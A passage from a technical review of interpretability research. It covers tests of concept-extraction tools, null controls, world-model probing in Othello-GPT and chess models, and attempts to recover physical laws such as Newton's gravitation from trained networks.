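HARP did better than a sparse autoencoder and an activation oracle at listing the main concepts in a passage. It was also better at telling whether a text expressed a concept or merely discussed a related topic, scoring 0.86 against the oracle's 0.76 and the autoencoder's 0.69 (guessing scores 0.5). The oracle was best at recovering secret words, with 80% against HARP's 73% and the autoencoder's 51%, but HARP made only one database search on this task.

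Balasubramanian and Feizi conclude that current trained tools don't yet extract significant insights beyond their training data, and compare such tools to a "lossy database". But similar scores don't prove that an oracle works by retrieval, and some details of the comparison favoured HARP. The judge accepted related words for the secrets, such as "music" for "song", which probably suits a method that looks for themes. HARP also did badly on summaries of legislation until the researchers added legal documents to its database, an adjustment they couldn't make to the other tools without retraining them.

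If a trained tool can't beat retrieval, its results don't show that the training was worthwhile. The secret words were ordinary English words, which any large collection of text contains. Invented facts would be a harder test, because neither a database nor a tool's training data would include them.

### Why passing a null control isn't enough

A null control is a candidate finding that researchers build to be empty or wrong, to see whether their test rejects it. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026), published in October, examines acceptance guards, the tests that a finding must pass before researchers accept it. It uses three rates:

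- The null acceptance rate is the share of null controls that a guard accepts.
- The positive acceptance rate is the share of genuine findings that it accepts, since a guard could reject every null by rejecting everything.
- The consequence agreement rate is the share of accepted findings that also pass a separate test of what they imply.

The study's simplest case comes from physics, where scientists often try to replace a complicated system with a few variables that predict their own future. A description that sets everything to zero does this perfectly, because zero stays zero. It passed this prediction test on 124 of 129 chaotic systems and failed on the other five for numerical reasons. A second test, which checked whether the description preserved chosen measurements of the original system, rejected the empty description every time. On simpler systems with known answers, the two tests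 together accepted all 24 correct descriptions and none of 72 null descriptions.

A similar problem arose when the researchers mapped one language model's activations onto another's. A common similarity score compares the two sets of activations without using the map, so it didn't change when they ruined the map with a random rotation. Checks based on this score or on how well the map fitted accepted 12 of 20 null maps, though they had rejected all of the weaker nulls tried first. The researchers also copied disturbances from one model to the other through the map and compared the effects. This test rejected every null and accepted all four genuine maps.

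For the result that gives the paper its title, the researchers labelled each sparse autoencoder feature with the next word that was most over-represented when the feature was active. They accepted the label if the word was more than four times as common as usual, a guard that rejected all 16 nulls. They then removed each accepted feature's contribution and checked whether the model got worse specifically at predicting the labelled word. It did for 45% of 405 features, compared with 0.5% of control features that were active about as often. The labels were therefore informative, but more than half failed to predict what the feature did.

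The second test may have wrongly failed some of those features. The researchers tried it on directions they had constructed to affect a given word. In the smaller of the two models, it detected 90% of these, but only 40% of the labelled features passed, so insensitivity can't explain most of the failures there. In the larger model, the test often missed even the constructed directions. Switching features on where they were normally inactive supported some further labels, and 70% passed at least one of the two tests. The models had at most 410 million parameters. The researchers also chose the nulls themselves, so other nulls might still pass.

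### The microprocessor that neuroscience couldn't explain

Findings can also be correct, and even causal, without explaining much. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied standard neuroscience tools to a simulation of the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I. Engineers understand this chip completely. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and uses small circuits such as adders to carry it out on numbers held in registers. Jonas and Kording recorded all 3,510 transistors in the simulation while the chip started up the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

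Jonas and Kording first disabled the transistors one at a time, much as a neuroscientist might study brain damage. Losing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and losing any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Some transistors were necessary for just one game, but they belong to general-purpose parts such as adders, which different games use differently. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that a transistor is specific to Donkey Kong because only that game needs it.

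The other tools were no better at revealing how the chip works. Some transistors switched at rates that closely tracked the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, but none of the five that Jonas and Kording showed was directly involved in setting that brightness. Average activity in different regions had brain-like rhythms that were by-products of the computation. A method for inferring how regions influence each other found, correctly, that the registers affect the accumulator, which holds the results of calculations, but it missed an influence in the other direction. Another method compressed the activity into six patterns and picked out the chip's clock and its signal for reading and writing memory. None of this revealed the cycle of fetching, decoding and executing instructions, or how transistors combine into adders.

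The study is a limited test of analysts because Jonas and Kording already knew the answer and deliberately used the tools naively instead of trying to piece the results together. They suggest that disabling transistors would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation. A null control wouldn't have exposed the Donkey Kong transistor as a false success, because disabling it does stop the game, but testing a prediction about a new game might have. They also discuss a more demanding test, in which the analyst must understand a part well enough to repair it or build a working replacement.

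### A checklist for claimed recoveries

1. Fix the answer key, the scoring rule and the number of guesses before the analyst opens the model.
2. Report coverage together with precision, and compare predictions with those of an account that always gives the commonest answer.
3. Give the same analyst black-box access alone and see how much of the score remains.
4. Repeat the whole analysis on randomized networks and on a trained model without the planted content.
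5. Give every probe a control task that matches the shortcut it might be using.
6. Measure how often the judge accepts a report written about a different model.
7. Plant something that the tool's own training data can't contain, and compare the tool with simple retrieval.
8. Test what each accepted claim implies, using an intervention that has already detected a known effect.

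## Models trained on board games

Othello suits this kind of test because a short program can compute the correct board after any list of moves, but the list itself shows very little of that board. It doesn't record which discs flipped or whose turn it was. The game starts with two black and two white discs on the four central squares, Black moves first, and a player with no legal move misses a turn. The random games that Li and colleagues used for training contain no strategy.

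A model given the opening E3, D3, C4 has to work out which discs each move flips. Black's E3 is legal because it traps the white disc on E4 between E3 and the black disc on E5. White's D3 then traps the black disc on D4 and turns it white, and Black's C4 turns it black again. D4 has changed colour twice in three moves, although it does not appear in the list of moves.

Memorizing games would not be enough to explain the legal predictions. Li and colleagues trained another model on 20 million games, none of which began with C5, one of the four possible first moves. This excluded a quarter of all possible games, but the model's top prediction was still illegal only 0.02% of the time on games it had not been trained on.

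### How the choice of labels hid the board

The probes that read the board with an error rate of only 1.7% were nonlinear, meaning they had a hidden layer. Li and colleagues had also tried linear probes, which compute a weighted sum of the activations for each label and pick the label with the highest sum. Even at the best layer, these were wrong 20.4% of the time, not much better than the roughly 27% on an untrained network. The researchers concluded that the model stored the board in a nonlinear form.

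Interventions that altered one square of the model's internal board supported the claim that the model used that board. The test compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board in 1,000 cases, counting each illegal move included and each legal move left out as an error. The intervention reduced the average number of errors per case from 2.72 to 0.12. The method worked even for boards that no legal game could produce.

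Neel Nanda thought these techniques might be too powerful. He expected networks to store features as directions in their activations, which a linear probe can read, so the failure of linear probes bothered him. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, he describes noticing neurons that fired on every other move. One responded to a white disc on D1 and a black disc on E2 when Black was to move, and to the opposite colours when White was to move. In both cases, D1 held an opponent's disc and E2 held a disc belonging to the player to move.

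This suggested labelling discs as "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player to move. Suppose the model stores +1 for mine and −1 for yours:

| Player to move | Disc | Label | Stored value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | Mine | +1 |
| Black | White | Yours | −1 |
| White | Black | Yours | −1 |
| White | White | Mine | +1 |

Black and white discs each give +1 on some turns and −1 on others, so colour can't be inferred from this value alone. Adding a second value for whose turn it is doesn't help a linear probe, because colour is the exclusive-or of the two values, which no weighted sum can compute. A probe with a hidden layer can compute it, and Nanda suspects the original probes did this.

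*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) tested the new labels on the same network. Linear probes were right 99.6% of the time with these labels, compared with 75% with black and white. A simpler intervention, adding a square's "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations at each layer, left 0.10 errors per case, about as few as the original method. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) also found linear representations of the board in Othello models, and its interventions suggested that the models used the board about halfway through their layers.

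The original labels correctly marked each square as black, white or empty, but an analyst who had tried only linear probes with those labels would have concluded that the model barely tracked the board. According to Nanda, Chris Olah predicted in advance that the model had an underlying linear representation, while Martin Wattenberg, who had worked on the original study, expected a truly nonlinear one.

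### The structure behind the directions

Linear probes describe the board with 192 separate directions, one for each combination of 64 squares and three states. Nothing in this description indicates that "mine on C4" and "mine on C5" have anything in common. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, tried a probe that has to reuse its parts. It learns one vector r for each square and one vector f for each state, and it turns the activations into a matrix B that records which state goes with which square. The score for state c on square s is:

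score(s, c) = rₛᵀ B f꜀

This probe used 52 numbers per square and two per state. It reached about 99% accuracy with 56,582 parameters, compared with 98,304 for the linear probes. One of the two dimensions for states separated empty squares from occupied ones, and the other separated "mine" from "yours". Interventions based on the probe left almost no errors, even when the researchers changed several squares at once. The researchers could also reconstruct the ordinary linear probes from its parameters, so the 192 directions may be projections of a more compact structure.

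Lee and colleagues didn't tell the probe which squares were neighbours, yet when they plotted the vectors for the squares, the rows and columns appeared in order along a curved surface. An analyst who had never heard of Othello might therefore be able to discover that the board is a grid, but would first need a way to find the 64 squares and three states, which Lee and colleagues supplied as labels.

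### Is it a world model?

Part of the disagreement is about definitions. *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) defines a world model as any internal representation from which the state can be reconstructed, and the Othello model clearly has one by that standard. It is less clear that the model represents the rules, or that its representation of the board is coherent enough to rely on in unusual positions.

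*From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) summarizes evidence from Keyon Vafa and his colleagues that a model's internal board can be incoherent. Two different openings can lead to the same board, so the same moves should be legal after both. A model trained on championship games sometimes predicted a move after one opening and rejected it after the other. It also produced mostly invalid games when the researchers replaced even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones. The model trained on random games didn't have these problems. However, later work by Vafa's group on models' inductive biases found that Othello models tend to confuse boards that have the same legal next moves.

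Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, offer an explanation. Many squares make no difference to which moves are legal next, so a model trained only to predict the next move might seem to have no reason to track them. But training can encourage a model to represent a square in three ways:

- *Direct learning* happens when the square helps to predict the next move.
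- *Pre-caching* happens when information about the square helps with later predictions, since attention lets the model look back at activations from earlier moves.
- *Circuit sharing* happens because the model applies the same weights at every move, so a computation that is useful at move 30 also runs at move 20, where it may not be needed.

The researchers trained a model, then repeated the training with the same data in the same order. At each step, they measured how far each of the three signals pushed the model towards its final representation of the board. These are the 95% confidence intervals for the totals, where a positive number means that the signal helped:

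| Training signal | Squares that affect the next move | Squares that don't |
|---|---|---|
| Direct learning | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-caching | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Circuit sharing | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |

Direct learning had no detectable effect on squares that don't matter for the next move, but the other two signals did. The model therefore still learned these squares, though less well. Linear probes read them less accurately at every layer, and the gap grew towards the end of the network.

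This fits the reported confusions, because two boards with the same legal moves can differ only in squares that don't currently matter. It also suggests a general limit on knowledge extraction. A model may represent parts of its world poorly because they rarely affect its predictions, and no tool can recover more detail about them than the model has.

### Many small rules

A person would find the current board by replaying the game one move at a time, but the model must find it another way. Nanda and colleagues point out that a transformer replaying the game would need as many layers as there are moves, and a game can last 60 moves while the model has only eight layers.

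In 2024, researchers proposed that the model relies mainly on a "bag of heuristics", many separate rules that each cover a small part of the board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from that work. A neuron in the second layer applies the rule that if A4 was just played and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 all count as the opponent's. This is correct if A4 trapped the discs on B4 and C4 against one on D4. If A4 was legal because of a different line, the rule can be wrong, and other parts of the model then have to outweigh it.

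Singh and colleagues looked for such rules automatically. For each neuron, they trained a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions, to predict the neuron's activation from the board, the latest move and the discs it flipped. Each prediction used at most four questions. In the sixth layer, trees explained more than 70% of the variance for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. Many of the rules described conditions that make a move legal. For example, a neuron might fire when an opponent's disc lies on a diagonal directly between an empty square and one of the player's own discs, since a disc on the empty square would trap the opponent's disc.

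To test whether the neurons affected the model's predictions, the researchers picked two patterns for each playable square, either of which would make a move there legal. They then switched off the neurons whose rules matched the first pattern. The move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 5.8% of positions where only the first pattern was present and 1.5% of positions where only the second was. Away from the centre of the board, the figures were 7.7% and 0.76%.

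These neurons therefore behave roughly as their rules describe, but they are far from the whole mechanism. Even in the first group, the move usually kept more than a tenth of its probability. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that the model must have other ways of making the prediction, and cite evidence of circuits that pass changes of ownership from one move to the next without following simple rules.

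The model doesn't always compute the board before the legal moves. Nanda and colleagues compared the layer at which the probes first got all 64 squares right with the layer at which the model's predictions first became correct. From about the middle of the game onwards, the predictions were sometimes correct at an earlier layer than the board, and this happened more often as the board filled up. The model may have a shortcut for endgames, when a larger share of the empty squares are legal moves. Changing the model's representation of the board still changed its predictions in these positions, so it seems to use both the board and the shortcut.

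There is also evidence that the model represents which discs the latest move flipped. Linear probes identified these discs with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of about 97 out of 100. When the researchers subtracted the "flipped" direction for one of these discs, the model's predictions moved towards those for a board on which that disc had not flipped, with errors falling from 1.69 to 0.49 per case.

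A model can have both a bag of heuristics and an internal board, because many local rules can jointly compute a board that the rest of the model uses. The heuristics matter more for someone trying to extract the rules of the game. The rule for legal moves in Othello fits in a sentence, but an analyst reading these neurons would find hundreds of fragments about particular squares and have to work out what they have in common. Singh and colleagues had the advantage of already knowing the rule, and they gave their decision trees the true board as input.

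### What different models and games share

If each model relied on its own arbitrary shortcuts, one might expect different models to represent Othello differently. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven types of language model on the game, including GPT-2, Llama 2 and Qwen2.5. When the models were trained on 2,000 random games, their top predictions were illegal moves between 34% and 77% of the time. When they were trained on the full set of about 20 million games, every model's error rate was below 0.1%, though the rates rose to between 2.8% and 6.2% when the models had to produce two moves in a row.

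Yuan and Søgaard looked for a linear map to align one model's activations with another's, because they distrust probes, which can pick up spurious correlations and don't show how information is arranged overall. After training on random games, GPT-2 and BART reached a similarity of 93% when the researchers gave the method pairs of matching positions from the two models, and 91% when they didn't.

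They consider this much stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier probing results, but that seems doubtful. They compared activations from the models' final layers, just before the next-move predictions. All the models make nearly the same predictions, so their final-layer activations could be similar even if they computed the moves differently. The interventions on individual squares are more direct evidence that the models represent the board internally.

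Chawla and colleagues instead varied the game. Along with standard Othello, they used three variants:

- In NoMidFlip, a move flips only the two discs at the ends of a trapped line.
- In DelFlank, trapped discs disappear instead of flipping, and a move is legal if it is next to one of the player's own discs.
- In Iago, the rules are standard but the researchers scrambled which word stands for which square.

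Researchers trained models with the same design as the original on 40 million games, half from one game and half from another. Linear probes trained on one game's boards could alter the model's internal board for the other game almost as effectively as that game's own probes. For standard Othello and Iago, the two sets of probe directions appeared unrelated, with a similarity of 0.03. After the best possible rotation, their similarity was 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions aligned by the same method. The model had apparently learned two versions of the same board representation, one rotated relative to the other.

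Standard Othello and NoMidFlip pose a harder problem, because the same list of moves can be legal in both and lead to different boards. The model used nearly the same directions for both games, and the directions differed most for squares whose contents were most likely to differ between the games. A small circuit in the fourth and fifth layers tracked which game was being played. When a list was legal in both games, the model put some probability on next moves that were legal in only one of them, and 48% of that probability went to standard Othello moves. Steering the circuit towards standard Othello raised this share to 68%, and steering it towards NoMidFlip cut it to 1%. Steering a different attention head as a control had no effect.

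MetaOthello is a useful testbed because the experimenters know both sets of rules and exactly where they conflict. Chawla and colleagues used the known difference between the games to find the circuit that switches between them. An analyst who studied only ordinary positions could easily miss this circuit. Disabling it reduced the probability on legal moves only from 99.9% to 96.4%, but it made moves that were legal only in the wrong game about a hundred times as likely. Finding the circuit still falls far short of extracting either set of rules.

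### Detecting broken rules

Cao and colleagues asked more directly whether the rules show up in the model's activations. They divided illegal moves into those on occupied squares, those on empty squares that trap nothing, and those that would have been legal for the other player. They also had the original model generate 1,000 games by sampling moves from its predictions, and 885 contained only legal moves. That is less impressive than a 0.01% error rate, but sampling sometimes picks unlikely moves, and one illegal move disqualifies a whole game.

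The researchers then took real games and replaced one move in each with an illegal one. A linear probe on the sixth layer distinguished legal moves from illegal ones with a score of 0.94 (guessing scores 0.5). A second probe, which also classified the type of violation, was right 78% of the time and was least accurate on occupied squares.

The probes needed labels from someone who knew the rules, so Cao and colleagues also built a detector that works without labels. It measures how far the activations move from one turn to the next, compares this distance with what is normal at that stage of a legal game, and looks for a drop after the suspect move. It scored 0.68 overall, 0.76 for moves that trapped nothing and 0.60 for moves on occupied squares. Measuring the distances in the features of a sparse autoencoder instead raised the overall score to 0.75.

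An analyst who had never heard of Othello could use this detector, because the training data would supply the legal games for comparison. But 0.75 was the best result from eight types of autoencoder, and picking the best one required knowing which moves were illegal. The detector also can't identify which rule a move broke. At its best threshold on the raw activations, it flagged 37% of legal replacement moves.

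### Chess and the missing test of strategy

Results from chess suggest that random games are a better test than human games of whether a model has learned the rules. In *CHESS-WORLD-MODEL*, Walker and Lyons (2026) trained four types of network on 10 million human games to output the complete position after every move, including details such as castling rights. Because the networks report the position directly, the benchmark tests whether they learned to track it, not whether an analyst can find it inside them.

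On new human games, the largest networks got the entire position right at least 99.95% of the time. On random legal games of the same lengths, they scored between 96.6% and 99.0%. Random games often last longer than human ones, and one network's score fell from 98.7% to 61.2% on full-length random games. Researchers who checked a probe only on human games could therefore mistake a model that relies on familiar positions for one that follows the rules.

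Researchers have recovered almost all of the Othello board and parts of the process that updates it, but a model trained on random moves has no strategy to find. Li and colleagues trained one model on about 140,000 championship games. Its top prediction was illegal 5.17% of the time, and nonlinear probes misread at least 9.4% of squares. It is unclear whether strategic play made the board less important to the model or the model had too few games to learn from.

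A test of strategy would also need known correct answers. Yuan and Søgaard mention a 2024 result that established a provably optimal strategy for Othello and suggest checking whether language models adopt similar strategies. An optimal strategy gives the best moves but not the reasons for them, so experimenters could score an analyst's strategic ideas by how well they predict those moves in new positions.

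## Models trained on simulated physics

Like Othello, planetary motion lets experimenters generate endless data from a rule they know exactly. This rule is also very compact. By Newton's law of gravitation, a star and a planet attract each other with a force

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the star, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. Any law that an analyst recovers must pass a simple check: when the distance doubles, the force falls to a quarter.

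A model can predict orbits without knowing Newton's law of gravitation. In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses with the sun at one focus. His geometry predicts their positions almost perfectly without involving forces. Newton's law explains the ellipses and also applies to problems that Kepler's geometry can't handle. Accurate orbit predictions therefore don't show whether a model has learned Kepler's geometry, Newton's law, or neither.

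In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) simulated 10 million solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets. They recorded the positions at intervals of either a week or six months, and divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins so that a transformer could treat positions like words. The trained model's predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in positions in solar systems it was not trained on.

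### What the model assumes when data are scarce

Every learner has an inductive bias, a tendency to fill gaps in its data in some ways rather than others. A physicist would generalize from a few measurements of a planet by considering the masses, relative positions and relative velocities, because in Newtonian mechanics these determine what happens next. Together they are the state of the system. Vafa and colleagues' inductive bias probe tests whether a model generalizes in this way. Unlike the probes described earlier, it looks at behaviour after fine-tuning and doesn't read activations:

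1. Make up a quantity that depends only on the state, such as a random weighted sum of its parts, and calculate it for 100 points on different orbits.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the model to predict this quantity from the orbits.
3. Record the copy's predictions for other orbits.
4. Repeat this with 100 made-up quantities, starting from the original model each time.
5. Check which orbits tend to get similar predictions, and compare the pattern with that of a simple method that receives the true state.

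The probe compares patterns because 100 examples don't determine a single correct answer for the other orbits. The orbit model did poorly, often making similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

The researchers used a simpler version for Othello and for a "lattice", where a walker on a line of five positions moves left, moves right or stays put. They gave each state a random label of 0 or 1. A model that generalizes by state should give the same label to two lists of moves that lead to the same state, without treating different states as the same. In this table, a score of 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. An LSTM is an older type of network that reads its input one step at a time.

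| Model | Lattice: matches same states | Lattice: separates different states | Othello: matches same states | Othello: separates different states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained LSTM | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Trained transformer | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Untrained transformer | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |

On Othello, training on 20 million games made the transformer no better at matching identical boards and worse at separating different ones. The trained model tended to confuse boards with the same legal moves, scoring 0.46 at separating those and 0.63 at separating the rest.

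However, a low score doesn't mean that the model contains little information about the board. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned transformers to predict which colour had more discs. The one already trained on Othello was right 96% of the time, compared with 75% for the one with no earlier training.

### Five laws of gravity

Vafa and colleagues also tested force directly. They fine-tuned the orbit model on the planets of our solar system, giving it the correct force at 1% of the points, and it predicted the force poorly at the rest. They then fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in 9,000 simulated systems, plus two labelled points from each of 1,000 test systems.

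To find out what law the model's predictions followed, they used symbolic regression. This is a computer search through formulas built from chosen variables and operations, looking for one that fits the numbers well without being too long. They ran it on five random samples of the predictions and got five different formulas. One was

F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁))

which doesn't include distance, so doubling the distance would leave the force unchanged. Two of the other formulas also left distance out. As a check, the researchers ran the same search on predictions from a simple method that looked up the two labelled examples with the most similar true states. It found Newton's law all five times. They concluded that the transformer relies on separate rules of thumb instead of one law.

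One weakness of this test is that a planet's mass has almost no effect on its orbit, for the same reason that heavy and light objects fall at the same rate. The simulated planets had at most a five-hundredth of their star's mass and didn't pull on each other. The transformer therefore had almost no way to infer the planet's mass, m₁, from positions, whereas the lookup method was given m₁ directly. The two labelled points per test system could make up for this, but only if the model combined them correctly with distance.

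The missing mass can't be the whole explanation, though. Vafa and colleagues trained another model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose motion should reveal both masses. Symbolic regression then gave F ∝ m₁/eʳ. Under this formula, the force falls to 37% when the distance doubles from 1 to 2 and to 14% when it doubles from 2 to 4, so it fails the check too.

The researchers also gave three leading language models of 2025 the positions of a planet and ten values of the force, without saying that the values were forces. The models mostly did badly at predicting the remaining values, even though such models can recite Newton's law. These models are well behind current ones, but the result illustrates that a model can recite a law and still not apply it.

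### Changing how the model sees orbits

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the failure on how Vafa and colleagues set up the training. The first problem is that a transformer starts out with unrelated representations for neighbouring bins, just as it does for two unrelated words, and has to learn which bins are close together. In the original orbit model, a linear readout of these representations explained only 86% of the variation in the bins' true positions. A model that represents positions this poorly will struggle to calculate distances, let alone forces.

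Liu and colleagues instead gave a new model the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Vafa and colleagues had found that this worked worse than bins. The likely reason is that small errors build up when a model feeds its own predictions back in, sometimes until the planet falls into the sun or flies away. Liu and colleagues added random noise to the earlier positions during training, which made the model better at recovering from such errors. With this change, ordinary coordinates gave more accurate predictions than bins.

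The forces were still not precisely readable from the model's activations. What made the difference was a third change, which the researchers call temporal locality: limiting how far back the model can look. In Newtonian mechanics, the current and previous positions are enough to work out the next one if the time step is short. The table gives the share of variation that linear probes explained at the best layer:

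| Positions the model can see | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The model with a long context window had apparently learned Kepler's geometry, and it also predicted orbits more accurately. An analyst who looked only for forces would have underestimated what it had learned.

Liu and colleagues' test was easier than the original in one respect. All of their planets orbited the same star, so the force depended only on the planet's current position, which the model received as input. They also didn't intervene on the activations, so it is unclear whether the short-view model uses the forces that the probes can read.

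### Frozen or fine-tuned?

A second reply is that fine-tuning damages the knowledge it is supposed to measure. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) trained an orbit model like the original and froze its weights. They trained a linear probe on 10,000 orbits to predict the force from the model's activations. On 50 test sets with conditions outside the training range, the probe's predictions correlated with the true force at 0.91. When they instead fine-tuned the whole model to predict force, the correlation was 0.05.

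Fine-tuning changed the model's later layers considerably and made speed and distance harder to read from them. Internò and colleagues attribute this to the narrow fine-tuning data, in which every planet orbited a star of the same mass. With so little variety, they argue, the model could reduce its errors by replacing general physics with shortcuts.

This explanation fits the poor predictions for our own solar system but not the five strange formulas, which came from a model that Vafa and colleagues had fine-tuned on thousands of systems with stars of different masses. Internò and colleagues also list a learning rate of 0.001 for fine-tuning, five times the rate that Vafa and colleagues chose after trying several. A higher rate changes the weights more at each step, so it could have caused some of the damage.

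The two sides also measure different things. A frozen probe tests whether force can be read from the activations given many labelled examples, while the inductive bias probe tests whether the model relies on the Newtonian state when it has few examples of a new task. A model could pass the first test and fail the second, because information can be present in one layer without guiding what the model learns next.

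A correlation above 0.90 doesn't establish an inverse-square law either. For whole-number distances from 1 to 10, 1/r and 1/r² have a correlation of 0.97, yet when the distance doubles, a force proportional to 1/r halves, while an inverse-square force falls to a quarter. Internò and colleagues also ran symbolic regression on their probe's readings. The best formula was 0.1/r² plus a leftover sine term. The inverse-square part contained neither mass, although Newton's law multiplies it by both. In a simpler candidate, 1/(1/r + 1.16), the force grows with distance. They have good evidence that the frozen model contains information about force, but they haven't recovered Newton's law from it.

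Their warning about fine-tuning is still useful, because fine-tuning can also make a model look better than it is. On a supernova simulation that every model predicted poorly, the frozen probe's energy estimates had a correlation of only about 0.2 with the true values. Fine-tuning the whole model raised the correlation to 0.71, presumably because the model learned to estimate energy during fine-tuning.

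Frozen probes have a similar problem. Internò and colleagues compared theirs with a probe on the raw positions, which scored 0.45, but not with one on an untrained network. *Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts* (Bao, 2026) includes that comparison. Bao looked for energy in models trained on video of a swinging pendulum. The quantity recovered from three trained models had a correlation of about 0.97 with the true energy, but in six untrained models the correlation ranged from 0.17 to 0.91. A correlation of 0.9 may therefore show only that the network preserves enough of its input for energy to be calculated.

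Bao's stronger evidence comes from two other tests. The same search found nothing comparable in models trained on a damped pendulum, which loses energy as it swings. When the original models predicted future frames without seeing new ones, the recovered quantity drifted, although an undamped pendulum's energy should stay constant. Nudging the quantity back towards its starting value reduced the prediction error by about 3% in all three models, while random corrections usually increased the error. In one model, however, several random corrections also reduced the error, and the best reduced it much more than the nudge did.

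### How far a network follows a law

Chen, Parker and Arora (2026), in *LAWFUL*, published in July, test whether a network follows a known law throughout the range where the law should hold. Their example is the Doppler law for radar:

f = 2v / λ

Here v is how fast an object moves towards or away from the radar, λ is the radar's wavelength, and f is the resulting shift in frequency. The network receives the positions of 53 markers on a walking person and predicts the radar signal. Neither v nor f appears in the data as a separate number. The data are real recordings, so nobody put the law into them deliberately, but physicists know the law well enough to check results against it.

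Chen and colleagues edited the recordings to change how fast the person moved towards or away from the radar. They tried many speeds, including negative ones, which reverse the motion. By the Doppler law, the average frequency shift should change in proportion, so halving the speed should halve the shift. Within the range the radar can measure, the network scored 0.988 for agreement with the law, where 1 is perfect. It also responded very little to changes in sideways speed, which is correct because sideways motion causes almost no Doppler shift.

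The tests went only 16% beyond the highest speed in the training data. At higher speeds, the network stopped following the law closely. This could be because it wasn't trained on such examples or because the radar can't measure those speeds, and the experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

To find the parts responsible, the researchers copied activations from runs on edited recordings into runs on the originals. Copying 9 of the network's 18 components reproduced 91% of the agreement score. For the attention heads, copying which moments they attended to mattered much more than copying the information they passed on. Chen and colleagues suggest that the network estimates speed by comparing positions at different times, and that which times it compares depends on how fast the person is moving.

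This is stronger evidence than a probe could give, but it covers one simple law in a small network, and the researchers supplied the law themselves. An analyst who didn't know about the Doppler effect wouldn't have known to vary speed towards the radar separately from sideways speed.

### Physics in video models

Classical physics engines store a few variables, such as each object's position and velocity, and use them for every calculation. In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar set of variables in V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2, two families of large models trained on video. They showed the models simulated clips of a ball whose speed, direction and acceleration they had set, but planted nothing in the models themselves.

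Linear probes could read speed and the size of the acceleration from the earliest layers, but direction only from about a third of the way through the network onward. At the same depth, probes began to distinguish possible events from impossible ones, such as an object vanishing. The activations that encoded direction had little more in common with those that encoded this distinction than random activations would, although a physics engine might use direction to judge whether an event is possible.

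The direction of motion was also spread across dozens of dimensions. Changing the activations along a single probe direction left the decoded motion more than 80 degrees from the target, while changing them along all the probe directions brought it within half a degree. Joseph and colleagues conclude that the models have no compact physical state like the one a physics engine uses. But they measured the effect of these changes by decoding the direction of motion again, which doesn't show how the models themselves use it.

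In *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026) built the model's simulated world, so they could check its predictions. Two discs move at constant speed, and the model receives them only as a row of 128 pixels. A linear probe explained 87% of the variation in the discs' positions and velocities. The researchers then changed the activations until the probe's output gave a new position for one disc. The next predicted frame scored −0.10 on a scale from −1 (matches the original world) to +1 (matches the edited one). The same method scored +0.82 on Othello.

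A network trained to turn the discs' true state directly into activations worked better. Overwriting the model's activations with the network's output scored +0.59. This seems to work because the output resembles a partly drawn version of the next frame, which the model then finishes. The model may never represent the discs' positions in the form the simulator uses.

Brodjian and colleagues explain this with the concept of a causal state, the smallest summary of the past that allows the best possible predictions. Training does not reward a model for keeping information outside this summary, even if the simulator used that information to generate the data. To test this explanation, they made the viewpoint change from frame to frame, so that the model had to summarize the scene before knowing where the next view would be from. In an eight-pixel version, the score for changing positions through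 the linear probe rose from +0.21 to +0.55.

Generating data from a law doesn't guarantee that a model trained on the data will learn the law, because the model may be able to predict well without it. Liu and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since a model given 100 positions had little need to compute forces. Experimenters who want to plant a law should choose a prediction task that is hard to do well without it.

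### Getting from readable quantities to a written law

A probe can show that force is readable, but it doesn't produce an equation. Symbolic regression can, and researchers have used it to look for natural laws since at least 2009. Vafa and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Lemos and others, who recovered Newton's law of gravitation from a network that was trained on orbits and had Newton's laws of motion built into its design. Liu and colleagues describe a wider group of "AI physicists" that recovered laws, often for physical systems more complicated than planets, but with strong assumptions such as symmetry built in.

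Analysts also contribute a lot when they set up the search. Vafa and colleagues supplied m₁, m₂ and r as the variables, allowed six operations, and limited the length of the formula. Newton's law is short when written with these variables and operations. Because r was the only variable for position and motion, the search could not find laws that depend on speed or direction. Someone who had never heard of gravity would start with columns of coordinates, which don't include mass.

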